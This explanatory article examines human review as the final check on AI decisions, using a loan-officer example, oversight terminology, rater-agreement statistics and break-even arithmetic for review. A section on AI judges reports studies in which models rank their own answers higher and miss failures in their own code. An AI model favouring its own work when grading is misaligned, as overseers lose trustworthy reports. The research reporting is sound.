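# Human judgement as the final check on AI

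## What the final human check is and what is claimed for it

In a human check on an AI system, a person, called the reviewer, examines the system's output or decision before it takes effect and has the power to change or stop it. For example, a doctor confirms or rejects a diagnosis that software proposes, or a civil servant signs a benefits decision that software drafted. Many laws, companies and researchers call for such a check on consequential decisions, and for people to keep control of those decisions however good the machines become.

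In December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. A reviewer may therefore have to judge work that they could not have produced, and methods for making AI behave as people intend are still imperfect.

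### The loan officer

A bank might use AI to decide personal loan applications. The system reads each application alongside the applicant's account history and credit record, produces a risk score, writes a short summary of its reasons, and marks the case "approve" or "decline". Before anything goes out, a loan officer opens the case, looks at what the AI has produced, and either releases the decision or changes it.

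Suppose one applicant is a self-employed roofer whose income fell for five months after an injury and has since recovered. The AI treats the fall as a trend and declines the loan. If the officer notices the mistake and approves it, the check has worked. The detection rate is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the officer catches and corrects. The officer can also do damage through a false override, such as turning down a sound borrower whom the AI had rightly approved.

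### Judging and deciding

The officer is doing two jobs that much of the discussion of human review treats as one. The first is human evaluation, which means judging how good, correct or acceptable the AI's output is. The second is human authority, which means having the right and the practical power to make the final decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes both in its definition of oversight, in which a person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. The paper is from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions.

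Evaluation and authority can exist without each other. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, an external advisory group looked at the work but, according to the EDPS, had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Australia's Robodebt scheme had the reverse problem. Between 2016 and 2019, it matched tax data against welfare claims and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

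A reviewer can also lose real authority while still signing off. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader describes a credit officer who approves every decision, after the AI has scored the risk, summarised the evidence and presented one option as the default. Bader gives no measurements to support his argument, but the bank example shows how this can happen. If the summary leaves out the roofer's injury, the officer can still approve the loan but won't know the reason to do so.

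Claims about evaluation and claims about authority also need different evidence. An experiment can measure how well officers evaluate decisions by counting how often they spot bad declines, but the result cannot settle whether a bank may leave lending to software, which is a question of authority. Even if every applicant is owed a human decision, it does not follow that the officer will spot a bad decline.

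### In, on and over the loop

The usual terms for these arrangements describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the system's repeated cycle of taking in information and acting on it. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives everyday examples of each position.

With a person in the loop, no decision takes effect until that person approves it. For example, an AI extracts the data from an application for social benefits, checks it against other records and drafts a resolution, and an employee then decides and signs. With a person on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone monitors it and can step in. A bank's software might block suspicious payments, for instance, while an analyst can review and reverse a block. A person over the loop, which datos.gob.es calls "human in command", sets the goals and limits and reviews overall results. A company might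 decide which kinds of customer email its AI may answer without anyone reading each reply. A human is out of the loop when nobody has any of these roles during operation, as with software that regulates a building's heating from sensor readings.

Only the first arrangement contains a human check in the strict sense, because it is the only one where the review comes before the decision takes effect. In the bank example, the customer's payment has already been blocked at the till when the analyst opens the case.

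The terms for human oversight have no settled meaning. Singapore's data protection commission, the PDPC, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms in its model framework for companies, and illustrates both with a driver who adjusts a GPS route during the trip. The European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 definitions appear in *Human Agency and Oversight*, counted intervention during the system's design as part of being "on" the loop. A company that reports a human "over" its AI may mean constant monitoring or an occasional audit.

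### Four claims

People who say that a human should have the last word on AI may be asserting any of four things:

1. People judge AI outputs well now.
2. People will go on judging them well as AI improves.
3. People should hold the final say even where they judge worse than the AI.
4. People must exercise that say on each decision, and not only over the system as a whole.

The first two are factual claims, so experiments can provide evidence for or against them. The third is mainly a claim about responsibility and legitimacy. The fourth may be justified on either basis, since someone might want every loan reviewed because officers catch errors, or because each applicant deserves a person's attention.

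Any one of these claims can be true while another is false. The bank's officers might catch most bad declines this year but miss them three years from now, when the AI weighs spending patterns that no officer can follow. Even if officers already do worse than the software, the bank might still owe its applicants a human decision. Someone can also consistently insist that people govern lending and be content for them to do so through credit policy, limits and audits, without anyone reviewing individual applications.

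The fourth claim is the hardest to act on. Datos.gob.es points out that pressure to remove the human check grows as systems improve, because monitoring a model that is right 99 per cent of the time looks wasteful. But at a bank with 200,000 loan applications a year, the remaining one per cent is 2,000 wrong decisions. The Commission's expert group, however, says in its definition of "in the loop" that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", and the PDPC gives high-speed financial trading as a case where it is unfeasible. Regulators tend to match the oversight to the stakes. The PDPC asks companies to weigh how probable and how severe the harm would be, and a checklist from the EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and accepts lighter methods elsewhere. Loans tend to need the stricter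 oversight, though less is at stake in a small overdraft than in a mortgage.

### Who defends the thesis

The best-known academic statement is *AI in the Loop* (2022), a conference announcement from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). In it, the institute's faculty object that "human in the loop" suggests a machine that runs more or less by itself, with occasional human input. They prefer "AI in the loop", meaning that people do the work and make the decisions with AI as an assistant. Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering and one of the conference hosts, says that human control should be the default and that autonomous systems should be used only rarely, in special circumstances. He adds that a company's profit motive is not a sufficient reason to move control from people to AI. This is roughly the third claim. The announcement has no data on whether a doctor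 with an AI assistant diagnoses better than the AI alone.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had earlier reached a similar position through design. Engineers had long used a ten-step scale, published by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, on which every gain in automation is a loss of human control. Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) replaced it with separate dimensions for automation and human control, so that a product can have a high degree of both. In a digital camera, one of his examples, the software handles focus and aperture, while the photographer still chooses the picture and the moment.

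Shneiderman's slogan, "Humans in the group; computers in the loop", comes from his essay *Human-Centered AI* (2021), which gives two reasons for human control. The first is that people, not machines, are responsible for outcomes, which holds for a mortgage decision whatever the quality of the software. The second is that machine-learning systems fail in novel situations because they lack common sense and higher cognition. That was a judgement about the systems of 2021, and applying it to those of 2026 would require fresh evidence.

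Shneiderman does not hold the fourth claim in general, however. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022) describes control over several time frames at once. In aviation, automatic systems run the engines by the millisecond, pilots fly the plane by the minute, ground controllers and airline managers adjust speed and flight plans by the hour, and managers decide on maintenance by the week. People stay in charge of the aircraft without approving each injection of fuel. A bank could divide control similarly, with an officer handling each loan and a credit committee reviewing the pattern of declined applications every month.

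Policy has moved in the same direction. By spring 2021, more than 50 countries had endorsed the OECD and G20 AI principles, which make "human-centric" AI a core goal, according to a reply to Shneiderman in *Maintaining Control Over AI* (Issues in Science and Technology).

Industry leaders make the promise too, in several versions. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says that accelerating at all costs would be a "suicide mission", and the company says it will put human control ahead of maximum capability. In Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (March 2025), the head of Docusign wants checkpoints for human judgement "when appropriate", and Salesforce's ethics chief says that people are not always rowing the boat but are steering the ship. Neither executive promises that a person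 will review every decision. Wang (2026) comes closer in *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one*. She draws on interviews with people who run AI in energy grids, payment networks and technology companies, and concludes that the organisations that expand their use of AI with confidence practise human judgement "around every automated decision".

Companies that sell AI have an interest in sounding reassuring, and interviews with managers cannot show that human judgement improved anything. Axios also quotes a dissenter in the industry, Stefano Soatto of UCLA and Amazon Web Services, who says we are used to trusting humans but "not all humans are trustworthy". The article ends by raising the possibility that the promise is a placeholder until AI improves, which casts doubt on the second claim.

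### The complaint about the phrase

Others think the phrase "human in the loop" is itself part of the problem. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) cite a typical definition, that the approach keeps human input in the decision process "at some level", and call it so vague as to be practically meaningless. The description in Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* is similarly vague, since the humans may provide guidance, correct errors or make final decisions, which are three different jobs. In one of the cases in Axios, OpenAI's Operator agent handed control back to users so that they could type in passwords and payment details, which put them in the loop without having them check the quality of anything.

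Wilson and colleagues trace the "in the loop" metaphor to remotely controlled machines. In such a machine, a signal runs from a sensor to a controller and an instruction runs back to a motor, so an engineer can put a person into the circuit. A loan decision has no such circuit, because information arrives from many places and the outcome goes to the applicant but does not routinely flow back to those sources. The phrase is also ambiguous, because a person in a control loop routinely acts, whereas someone kept "in the loop" by a colleague receives information and is not normally expected to act. A bank could therefore copy its officers on every decision and truthfully describe them as in the loop.

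The term "humanwashing", modelled on greenwashing, describes using talk of human involvement to present a system in the best possible light. There is also a legal incentive to do this, since some protections in EU data law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The paper is equally critical of the phrase "computers in the loop", because reversing "humans in the loop" keeps the same misleading picture. It proposes asking instead who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention has any effect.

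This is a good criticism of the phrase, but it doesn't undermine the practice. Wilson and colleagues themselves think that people and machines can be combined well if designers attend to the details. Anyone who claims to have a human check should therefore be able to describe it as concretely as the loan officer's.

### What the officer needs

For the check on the loan to be real, the officer needs information, competence, time and the power to say no.

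Information means the application and the records behind it as well as the AI's summary, because the summary alone may not reveal the roofer's injury. The EDPS also wants systems to give a confidence level and a clear rationale for their outputs. Competence means understanding lending and knowing where this particular system tends to go wrong. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers used a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence, and according to the EDPS they often lacked the training to interpret its scores.

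An officer with 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. That may be enough for a clear approval, but not for five months of irregular income. A button on the screen does not by itself give the officer the power to say no. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

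Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more abstract list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, starting from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. A person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it, and the person knows of the danger and of that action, is able to choose the action and carry it through, and wants to do so. They call these conditions causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two largely match the officer's power, information and competence. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive to the task, which is one reason why time matters and why automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it, threatens even a well-equipped reviewer.

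A bank cannot give its loan officers fitting intentions by improving their screens or lightening their caseload. The EDPS summarises experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, some from an AI that was not, and others saw none. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and participants tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer with plenty of time and full authority may still let an unfair refusal through if it looks like what the bank wants.

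## How people evaluate AI outputs and how far they agree

To measure what share of bad declines a loan officer catches, someone has to know which declines were bad. A bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid, but never whether the people it turned away would have. Similarly, no later event will show whether the AI's summary of a case was clear. Outputs like these can only be checked against other people's judgement, so the quality of the check depends heavily on how those people record their judgements and how often they agree.

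### Scores, checklists and votes

The simplest method is to score outputs on a scale. A bank could ask experienced staff to rate the AI's case summaries from 1 to 5. This is quick, but one person may give a 3 where another would give a 4, and the number alone doesn't show why. A summary that leaves out a roofer's injury may still get a 4 from someone who likes its clarity.

A rubric splits the score into named qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and describes what a high or low score on each looks like. A checklist goes further and consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary gives the cause of a fall in income or mentions the recovery. Checklists leave less room for personal standards, but they only reveal omissions that their writer anticipated.

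Pairwise comparison avoids the scale altogether. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. To turn thousands of such choices into a ranking, researchers borrow a formula from chess, the Elo system, in which each model has a rating R and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and each side wins half the time. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, and A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64 per cent. A lead of 200 points raises it to 76 per cent. A model rated 100 points below another on a leaderboard therefore wins more than a third of their comparisons. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would change no prediction. The ratings rank models but do not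 measure whether any of their answers was good enough to use.

In chess, a player's rating changes after every game by K × (S − E), where S is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), E is the predicted chance of winning and K sets the size of the step. With K at 32, a player who beats an opponent rated 100 points higher gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20 points. Because ratings are updated one game at a time, the final ratings depend on the order of the games. Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two anonymous answers to their own prompts, avoids this by fitting all the votes at once, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) explains. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength θ and sets the chance that A beats B at exp(θA) / (exp(θA) + exp(θB)). This is the same curve that chess ratings use to predict E, in different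 units. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support conversations, converts the strengths to chess-like ratings by multiplying each one's distance from the average by 400/ln 10 and adding 1,500.

Arena rates AI models by users' votes, but the length and formatting of answers sway voters whatever the content. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, notes that Arena corrects its ratings for both, so the guide goes too far in claiming that the sum of votes "reveals true model quality". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the best performer. This distorts the ratings because even among 20 equally good versions, one will come top by luck, with a score that overstates its quality.

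### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters mark the bank's AI summaries "good" or "bad" and agree on 80 per cent of them. That sounds high, but they would agree fairly often even if they marked at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Kappa is (po − pe) / (1 − pe), where po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 80 per cent of summaries and each calls 70 per cent of them good. By chance, both would say "good" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the time and "bad" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time, so pe is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means their agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

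The correction for chance agreement has the largest effect when most items are good, as they usually are in a human check. If two raters each call 90 per cent of the summaries good, they would be expected to agree on 82 per cent of them even if they rated at random. Observed agreement of 80 per cent then gives a kappa of −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to larger groups of raters and to ordered scales, where a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For rankings, researchers often use Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.34 means the two people put 67 per cent of pairs in the same order.

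Disagreement among people also limits how closely any judge, human or machine, can appear to match them. If every summary really is either good or bad, and two raters each misjudge one in ten at random, they will agree with each other on 82 per cent of summaries. A judge that is never wrong will agree with each rater on only 90 per cent, because the rater's mistakes will look like the judge's.

When raters give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, a judge's correlation with them is capped at the square root of their reliability, which is the share of the variation in their scores that reflects something they have in common. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) calculates this cap for experts who rated the coherence of news summaries. A single expert's reliability was 0.56, so even a perfect judge could correlate with that expert at no more than 0.75. Averaging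 three experts' scores raises the reliability to 0.79 and the cap to 0.89. A judge that correlates with that average at 0.6 is therefore closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. The calculation assumes that raters err independently, so it counts any mistake they share as reliability.

### An expert panel at work

Few studies have used expert evaluation on the scale of *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), in which 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. Each question had a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer would do. Six AI models answered all the questions. Two experts then graded every answer separately, without knowing which model had written it. They scored five qualities from 1 to 5, went through the checklist and ranked the six answers by preference. Each question took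 about five hours, and the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours.

An answer counted as solving the task if it averaged at least 3 on the rubric and met at least 60 per cent of the checklist. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9 per cent of the tasks, and the weakest, Mistral Large, solved 18.4 per cent. The experts also wrote their own answers to 33 of the questions, which solved 92.4 per cent and came first in 74 per cent of the rankings.

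There are reasons to discount both results somewhat. Question writers had to revise each question until a smaller AI model met no more than 60 per cent of the question's checklist, which took about 30 revisions on average, so the set leaves out questions that model found easy. The experts who wrote the answers had also written the questions and checklists, which would help anyone score well. The gap between experts and models is probably real, but the study's design accounts for part of it.

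The figures on agreement are more relevant to a human check. Arnal and colleagues also had an AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, grade everything the same way. The table shows how far the resulting rankings agree, measured by Kendall's tau.

| Basis of the ranking | Two experts | AI judge and one expert | AI judge and the experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Rubric scores | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
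| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Two qualified people who spent hours on the same six answers ranked a given pair in the same order only about two-thirds of the time. The checklist increased agreement somewhat. But their judgements were steady when averaged over many questions. A sample of about 100 questions was typically enough to distinguish each model from the next in the ranking, and the ten harshest graders ranked the models in almost the same order as the ten most lenient. A human check on a single decision has no such averaging, so the result depends on who reviews the case.

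The AI judge agreed with individual experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues reject the conclusion that it represents expert opinion better than one expert does. They point out that it exaggerated the differences between models, scoring the best 4.54 and the weakest 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04. The exaggeration is only part of an explanation, because Kendall's tau depends on the order of the scores, which stretching the scale doesn't change. More likely, one person's ranking of six long answers is quite noisy, and the AI judge's is less so. Even a judge that always put the models in their usual order, without reading the answers, might do well on this measure.

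The AI judge also ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did, but differed on how good the answers were. The weakest model met 27 per cent of the checklist items by the AI judge's count and 38 per cent by the experts' count. Anyone who needs a pass mark, and not just a ranking, would therefore get different results from the two.

### AI judges and their biases

An AI judge is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of AI models. A judge can apply the same rubric to thousands of answers overnight, whereas nobody can evaluate every version of every model by hand when each expert grader needs five hours per question. Researchers usually check a judge first on a sample that people have rated, because it is used in place of those raters and its consistency alone is little evidence that it scores as they would. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026)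 had two small, older models score 300 answers three times each. One gave the same score all three times on 97 per cent of the answers and the other on 92 per cent, but their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.28 and 0.34. The nine people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.97, so disagreement among them cannot explain the models' low correlations.

Researchers have known for years that AI judges have several biases. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which AI judges changed their verdict when the order of two answers was swapped, favoured long answers, and favoured their own outputs or those of related models. AI judges and people seem to apply different standards even to wordiness. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with raw length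 at 0.87, and people's ratings at 0.44. Presumably people don't call a long answer wordy if it needed the space.

Self-preference is harder to measure, since a strong model may rank its own answer first because the answer is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing how different models rank the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. All eight showed the effect, from 0.32 positions for the smallest Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

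Removing the grading criteria did little to reduce the bias, leaving it at 1.26 positions. Revealing the models' names reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same questions, so the judges were evidently responding to something in the text, perhaps style, rather than to the names. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. The study cannot yet show which rankings a doctor would endorse, because the physicians' own blind review was still incomplete.

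Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had AI judges apply criteria that a computer can verify, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a test, so each verdict could be checked. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to pass it wrongly if the output was their own. The size of the effect varied greatly, and on the instruction-following tasks it was statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges. On coding tests GPT-5 gave the correct verdict 97 per cent of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code as in code by unrelated models. This is a concern for any company that uses one model both to draft work and to check it. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

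### How comparisons with people mislead

The usual evidence for an AI judge is a measure of how closely it agrees with people. Two 2026 papers show how that measure can mislead. One examines how researchers combine people's ratings, and the other examines which people gave the ratings.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three sets of software ratings. In one set, six people had rated 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, on how well they explained the reason for the change. The median of the six ratings was treated as the correct answer, and GPT-4's agreement with it was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha. The six people's agreement with one another was 0.69, so GPT-4 appeared to do better than people.

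The comparison favours GPT-4 because it was compared with the median of the human raters, while people were compared with one another. A median evens out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than one person's raw scores. He and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each rater with the median of the other five. The human figure rose to 0.78, slightly above GPT-4's. On the most disputed half of the messages, it rose from 0.40 to 0.57, and GPT-4's lead, at 0.63, was no longer statistically significant.

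A second distortion comes from singling out disputed items. Three people rated each of a set of short code descriptions, and on some they all gave different scores for content. On those, the people's agreement was close to zero, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.41 to 0.45. He and colleagues then put a person in the machine's place by holding back one rater and using the other two's scores to decide which items counted as disputed. The held-back person's lead was 0.48 on descriptions of Java code and 0.39 on Python, larger than GPT-4-turbo's on the same test. Selecting items because two people disagreed about them is bound to make those two look less reliable than any third rater.

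Newer models gave largely similar results. In judging how well a commit message describes what changed, a held-out person scored 0.65, while Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.45 and 0.54. The main exception was code readability, where two systems that pool several AI verdicts scored about the same as people, though the nine students who rated readability hardly agreed among themselves (alpha 0.23). In EuroExec, by contrast, the AI judge agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did. The two studies used different material, raters and judges, so it would be rash to generalise from either about whether an AI judge can replace one human rater.

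He and colleagues recommend keeping human review for contested items. That is sensible if the aim is for a person to take responsibility for close calls. The case for it is weaker if the aim is accuracy, because a second person would probably have decided those items differently.

The choice of raters can affect measured agreement even more than how it is calculated. Narayanan used 1,600 news summaries, written by 16 systems from 100 articles, which three experts and five online crowdworkers had rated under the same instructions. An AI judge's scores for all the summaries correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality being rated, and with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07. The same judge would therefore look decent or useless depending on which group's ratings a researcher used.

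The crowdworkers' ratings were consistent, which suggests they were not careless. Each one's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at about 0.62. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the machine's did, and a machine judge 64 times larger than the smallest one tested came no closer. The crowdworkers seem to have responded to the article rather than the summary. The source article accounted for 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in their ratings, while the system that wrote the summary accounted for about 1 per cent, no more than expected by chance. Among the experts, the system accounted for 18 to 34 per cent. A panel can therefore be statistically reliable and still be useless for comparing summarisers. The finding rests on a single dataset, partly because hardly any others publish two panels' ratings of the same items.

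Some outputs may have no common standard for a judge to match. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, with stories by models without that training. An AI judge built from several models had earlier correlated fairly well with human ratings of stories (0.646). On 60 new pairs of stories, the judge preferred the reasoning model's story 59 times.

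Seven students of English and psychology read the same pairs of stories without knowing the source. They gave the reasoning models 55 per cent of their overall votes, and their agreement was barely above chance (alpha 0.070). One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 80 per cent of pairs and another in 37 per cent. The readers leaned towards GPT-5 over GPT-4o. They leaned slightly, if at all, towards DeepSeek-V3 over its reasoning counterpart R1, whereas the judge chose R1 in 19 pairs out of 20. The judge tended to rate stories with shorter sentences as more engaging (a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and score), and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences.

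The study had only seven readers, all at one university, who had to choose even when they had no preference, so it supports only limited conclusions about literary taste. But it does show that a judge can pass validation and then give near-unanimous verdicts where people show no such agreement. The validation used stories of very unequal quality, on which human raters had agreed well (alpha about 0.72). Choosing between stories of similar quality is a different task. Five versions of the judge all leaned the same way, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed the problem.

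### When users rate the reputation

What people are told about a model before they see any output can also distort their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models. Participants first read a page that described their model correctly, as a stronger one, or as a weaker one. They then used it to recreate a picture, write a job-related message and invent funny acronyms.

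People who expected a stronger model than the one they were given rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before they started, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after they used the model for three tasks, but it did not close. The quality of their work depended on which model they actually used, not on how it was described. How much someone's opinion of the model changed had no detectable link with the quality of their work (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on two questionnaires). The change was associated with whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and how much more capable they felt (0.47 and 0.36).

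A weakness of the study is that GPT-5 graded the quality of the work, and its grades correlated with human raters' at only 0.30, about as well as those raters agreed with each other. Noisy grades make any link with quality harder to find. However, the grades were accurate enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the result. Morabito and colleagues conclude that evaluators should either not know which model they are rating or report beforehand what they expect of it. Chatbot Arena hides the names, though regular users may recognise a model by its style. A reviewer at work nearly always knows which system produced the output and what the supplier promised.

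### Which judgements can serve as the reference

The best reference is a group of people who know the work, judge it separately, do not know who or what produced it, and apply criteria fixed in advance. EuroExec comes close to this. Expertise matters because it helps people notice differences in quality, so it is worth checking that the experts' scores reflect those differences. A panel whose scores do not differ between good and bad systems is a poor reference, however qualified its members are.

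Evaluators can easily lose their independence. The experts who rated the news summaries worked in two rounds, and in the second they could see their colleagues' scores from the first. Their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some will have corrected real oversights and others may have just gone along with their colleagues, but we can't tell from the higher figure how much each contributed. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming a view can lose independence in a similar way.

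Clear criteria help people agree when the question isn't a matter of taste. In EuroExec, the correlation between two experts' scores was 0.29 on the rubric and 0.52 on the checklist. But the students who judged the stories split almost evenly, even though every page began with definitions of all five qualities. A single "correct" label misrepresents opinion on questions of taste, so evaluations should report the spread of opinion instead.

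Open votes and satisfaction scores are good evidence of what people like, but poor evidence that a diagnosis or credit decision was right, especially when voters know which brand of AI they are judging. Ratings from anonymous crowdworkers may be fine for simple tasks, but only after someone has checked that the ratings vary with the quality being measured.

By these standards, the loan officer's performance cannot be measured against the officer's own decisions, because the officer works alone, has already seen the AI's recommendation and knows what the bank would prefer. To estimate the officer's detection rate, the bank would need several experienced lenders to decide a sample of the same cases separately, using the original records and without seeing the AI's recommendation. Even then, two lenders would sometimes disagree about a case like the roofer's.

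## When a human check makes decisions more accurate

A human reviewer makes decisions more accurate by correcting the AI's wrong answers, but less accurate by overriding correct ones. For a yes-or-no decision such as a loan, simple arithmetic shows which effect is larger.

### Errors caught and errors added

Let e be the AI's error rate, d the reviewer's detection rate and f the rate of false overrides, as a share of the AI's correct decisions. The reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the AI's errors and spoils a share f of its correct decisions, so the error rate after review is:

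e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the loan officer catches half of the AI's wrong decisions and overturns 5 per cent of its right ones. If the AI is wrong on 10 per cent of loans, 1,000 applications will include 100 AI errors. The officer corrects 50 of them but also overturns 45 of the 900 correct decisions. That leaves 95 wrong decisions, only five fewer than with no review.

Now suppose the bank buys a better system, which is wrong only 2 per cent of the time. The officer corrects 10 of the 20 errors but overturns 49 of the 980 correct decisions, so the bank ends up with 59 wrong decisions (5.9 per cent) instead of the 20 it would have had without the check. The officer is no worse at the job than before, but there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn.

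Review breaks even when the errors caught equal the errors added, so that ed = (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives:

e = f / (d + f)

For this officer the break-even point is 0.05/0.55, or about 9.1 per cent. Review lowers the number of wrong decisions if the AI errs more often than that, and raises it if the AI errs less often. Training the officer to catch 80 per cent of errors instead of 50 would lower the break-even point to 5.9 per cent, while cutting false overrides from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would lower it to 2.0 per cent. When the AI is usually right, reducing false overrides therefore improves accuracy more than catching more errors does.

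The formula treats d and f as fixed, but they probably aren't. The errors that remain in a better system may be harder to spot, and an officer who rarely sees a mistake may stop looking for one.

### When some mistakes cost more

Counting wrong decisions treats them all as equally bad. Suppose an uncaught AI error costs the bank ten times as much as a false override, perhaps because the AI's errors are mostly approvals of loans that will never be repaid, while the officer's are mostly rejections of sound borrowers. If a false override costs 1 unit, the AI that errs 2 per cent of the time costs 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 units per application without review. With review, the errors the officer misses cost 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 units and the false overrides cost 0.049 × 1 = 0.049, for a total of 0.149. Review therefore saves the bank money even though it nearly triples the number of wrong decisions.

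If an uncaught error does k times as much harm as a false override, the break-even point becomes f / (kd + f), which is about 1 per cent when k is 10. If instead a false override does ten times as much harm as an uncaught error, the AI would have to be wrong half the time before this officer's review was worth having. Anyone who defends a check by arguing that AI errors are especially harmful therefore needs to show that the reviewer's own errors are less harmful.

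Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out a rule for software that reads financial documents. If the software's reading is correct with probability q, an error costs L, a review costs c, and a reviewed item is still wrong with probability r, then review is worthwhile only when:

q < 1 − r − c/L

In the loan example with a 10 per cent error rate, q is 0.90 and r is 0.095. If every wrong decision costs the bank £2,000, review saves £10 per application on average. A two-minute review might cost less than that, but a half-hour review would not.

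The detection rate depends on how much time the reviewer spends. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked 25 faulty drafts per condition and caught 32 per cent of the faults when allowed to look up one item, 48 per cent with three and 100 per cent with nine. If a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, checking every draft saves time once more than 4.5 per cent of drafts are faulty. People may not search as methodically as the model did, but they face the same trade-off between time spent checking and errors missed.

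### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

A bank could send the officer only the cases where the AI is least certain. Suppose the AI that errs 2 per cent of the time decides 10,000 applications, and the 1,000 least certain cases contain 150 of its 200 errors. The error rate among those cases is 15 per cent, above the officer's break-even point. Reviewing them would cut the errors among them from 150 to about 118, and the total from 200 to about 168. Reviewing all 10,000 would raise the total to 590.

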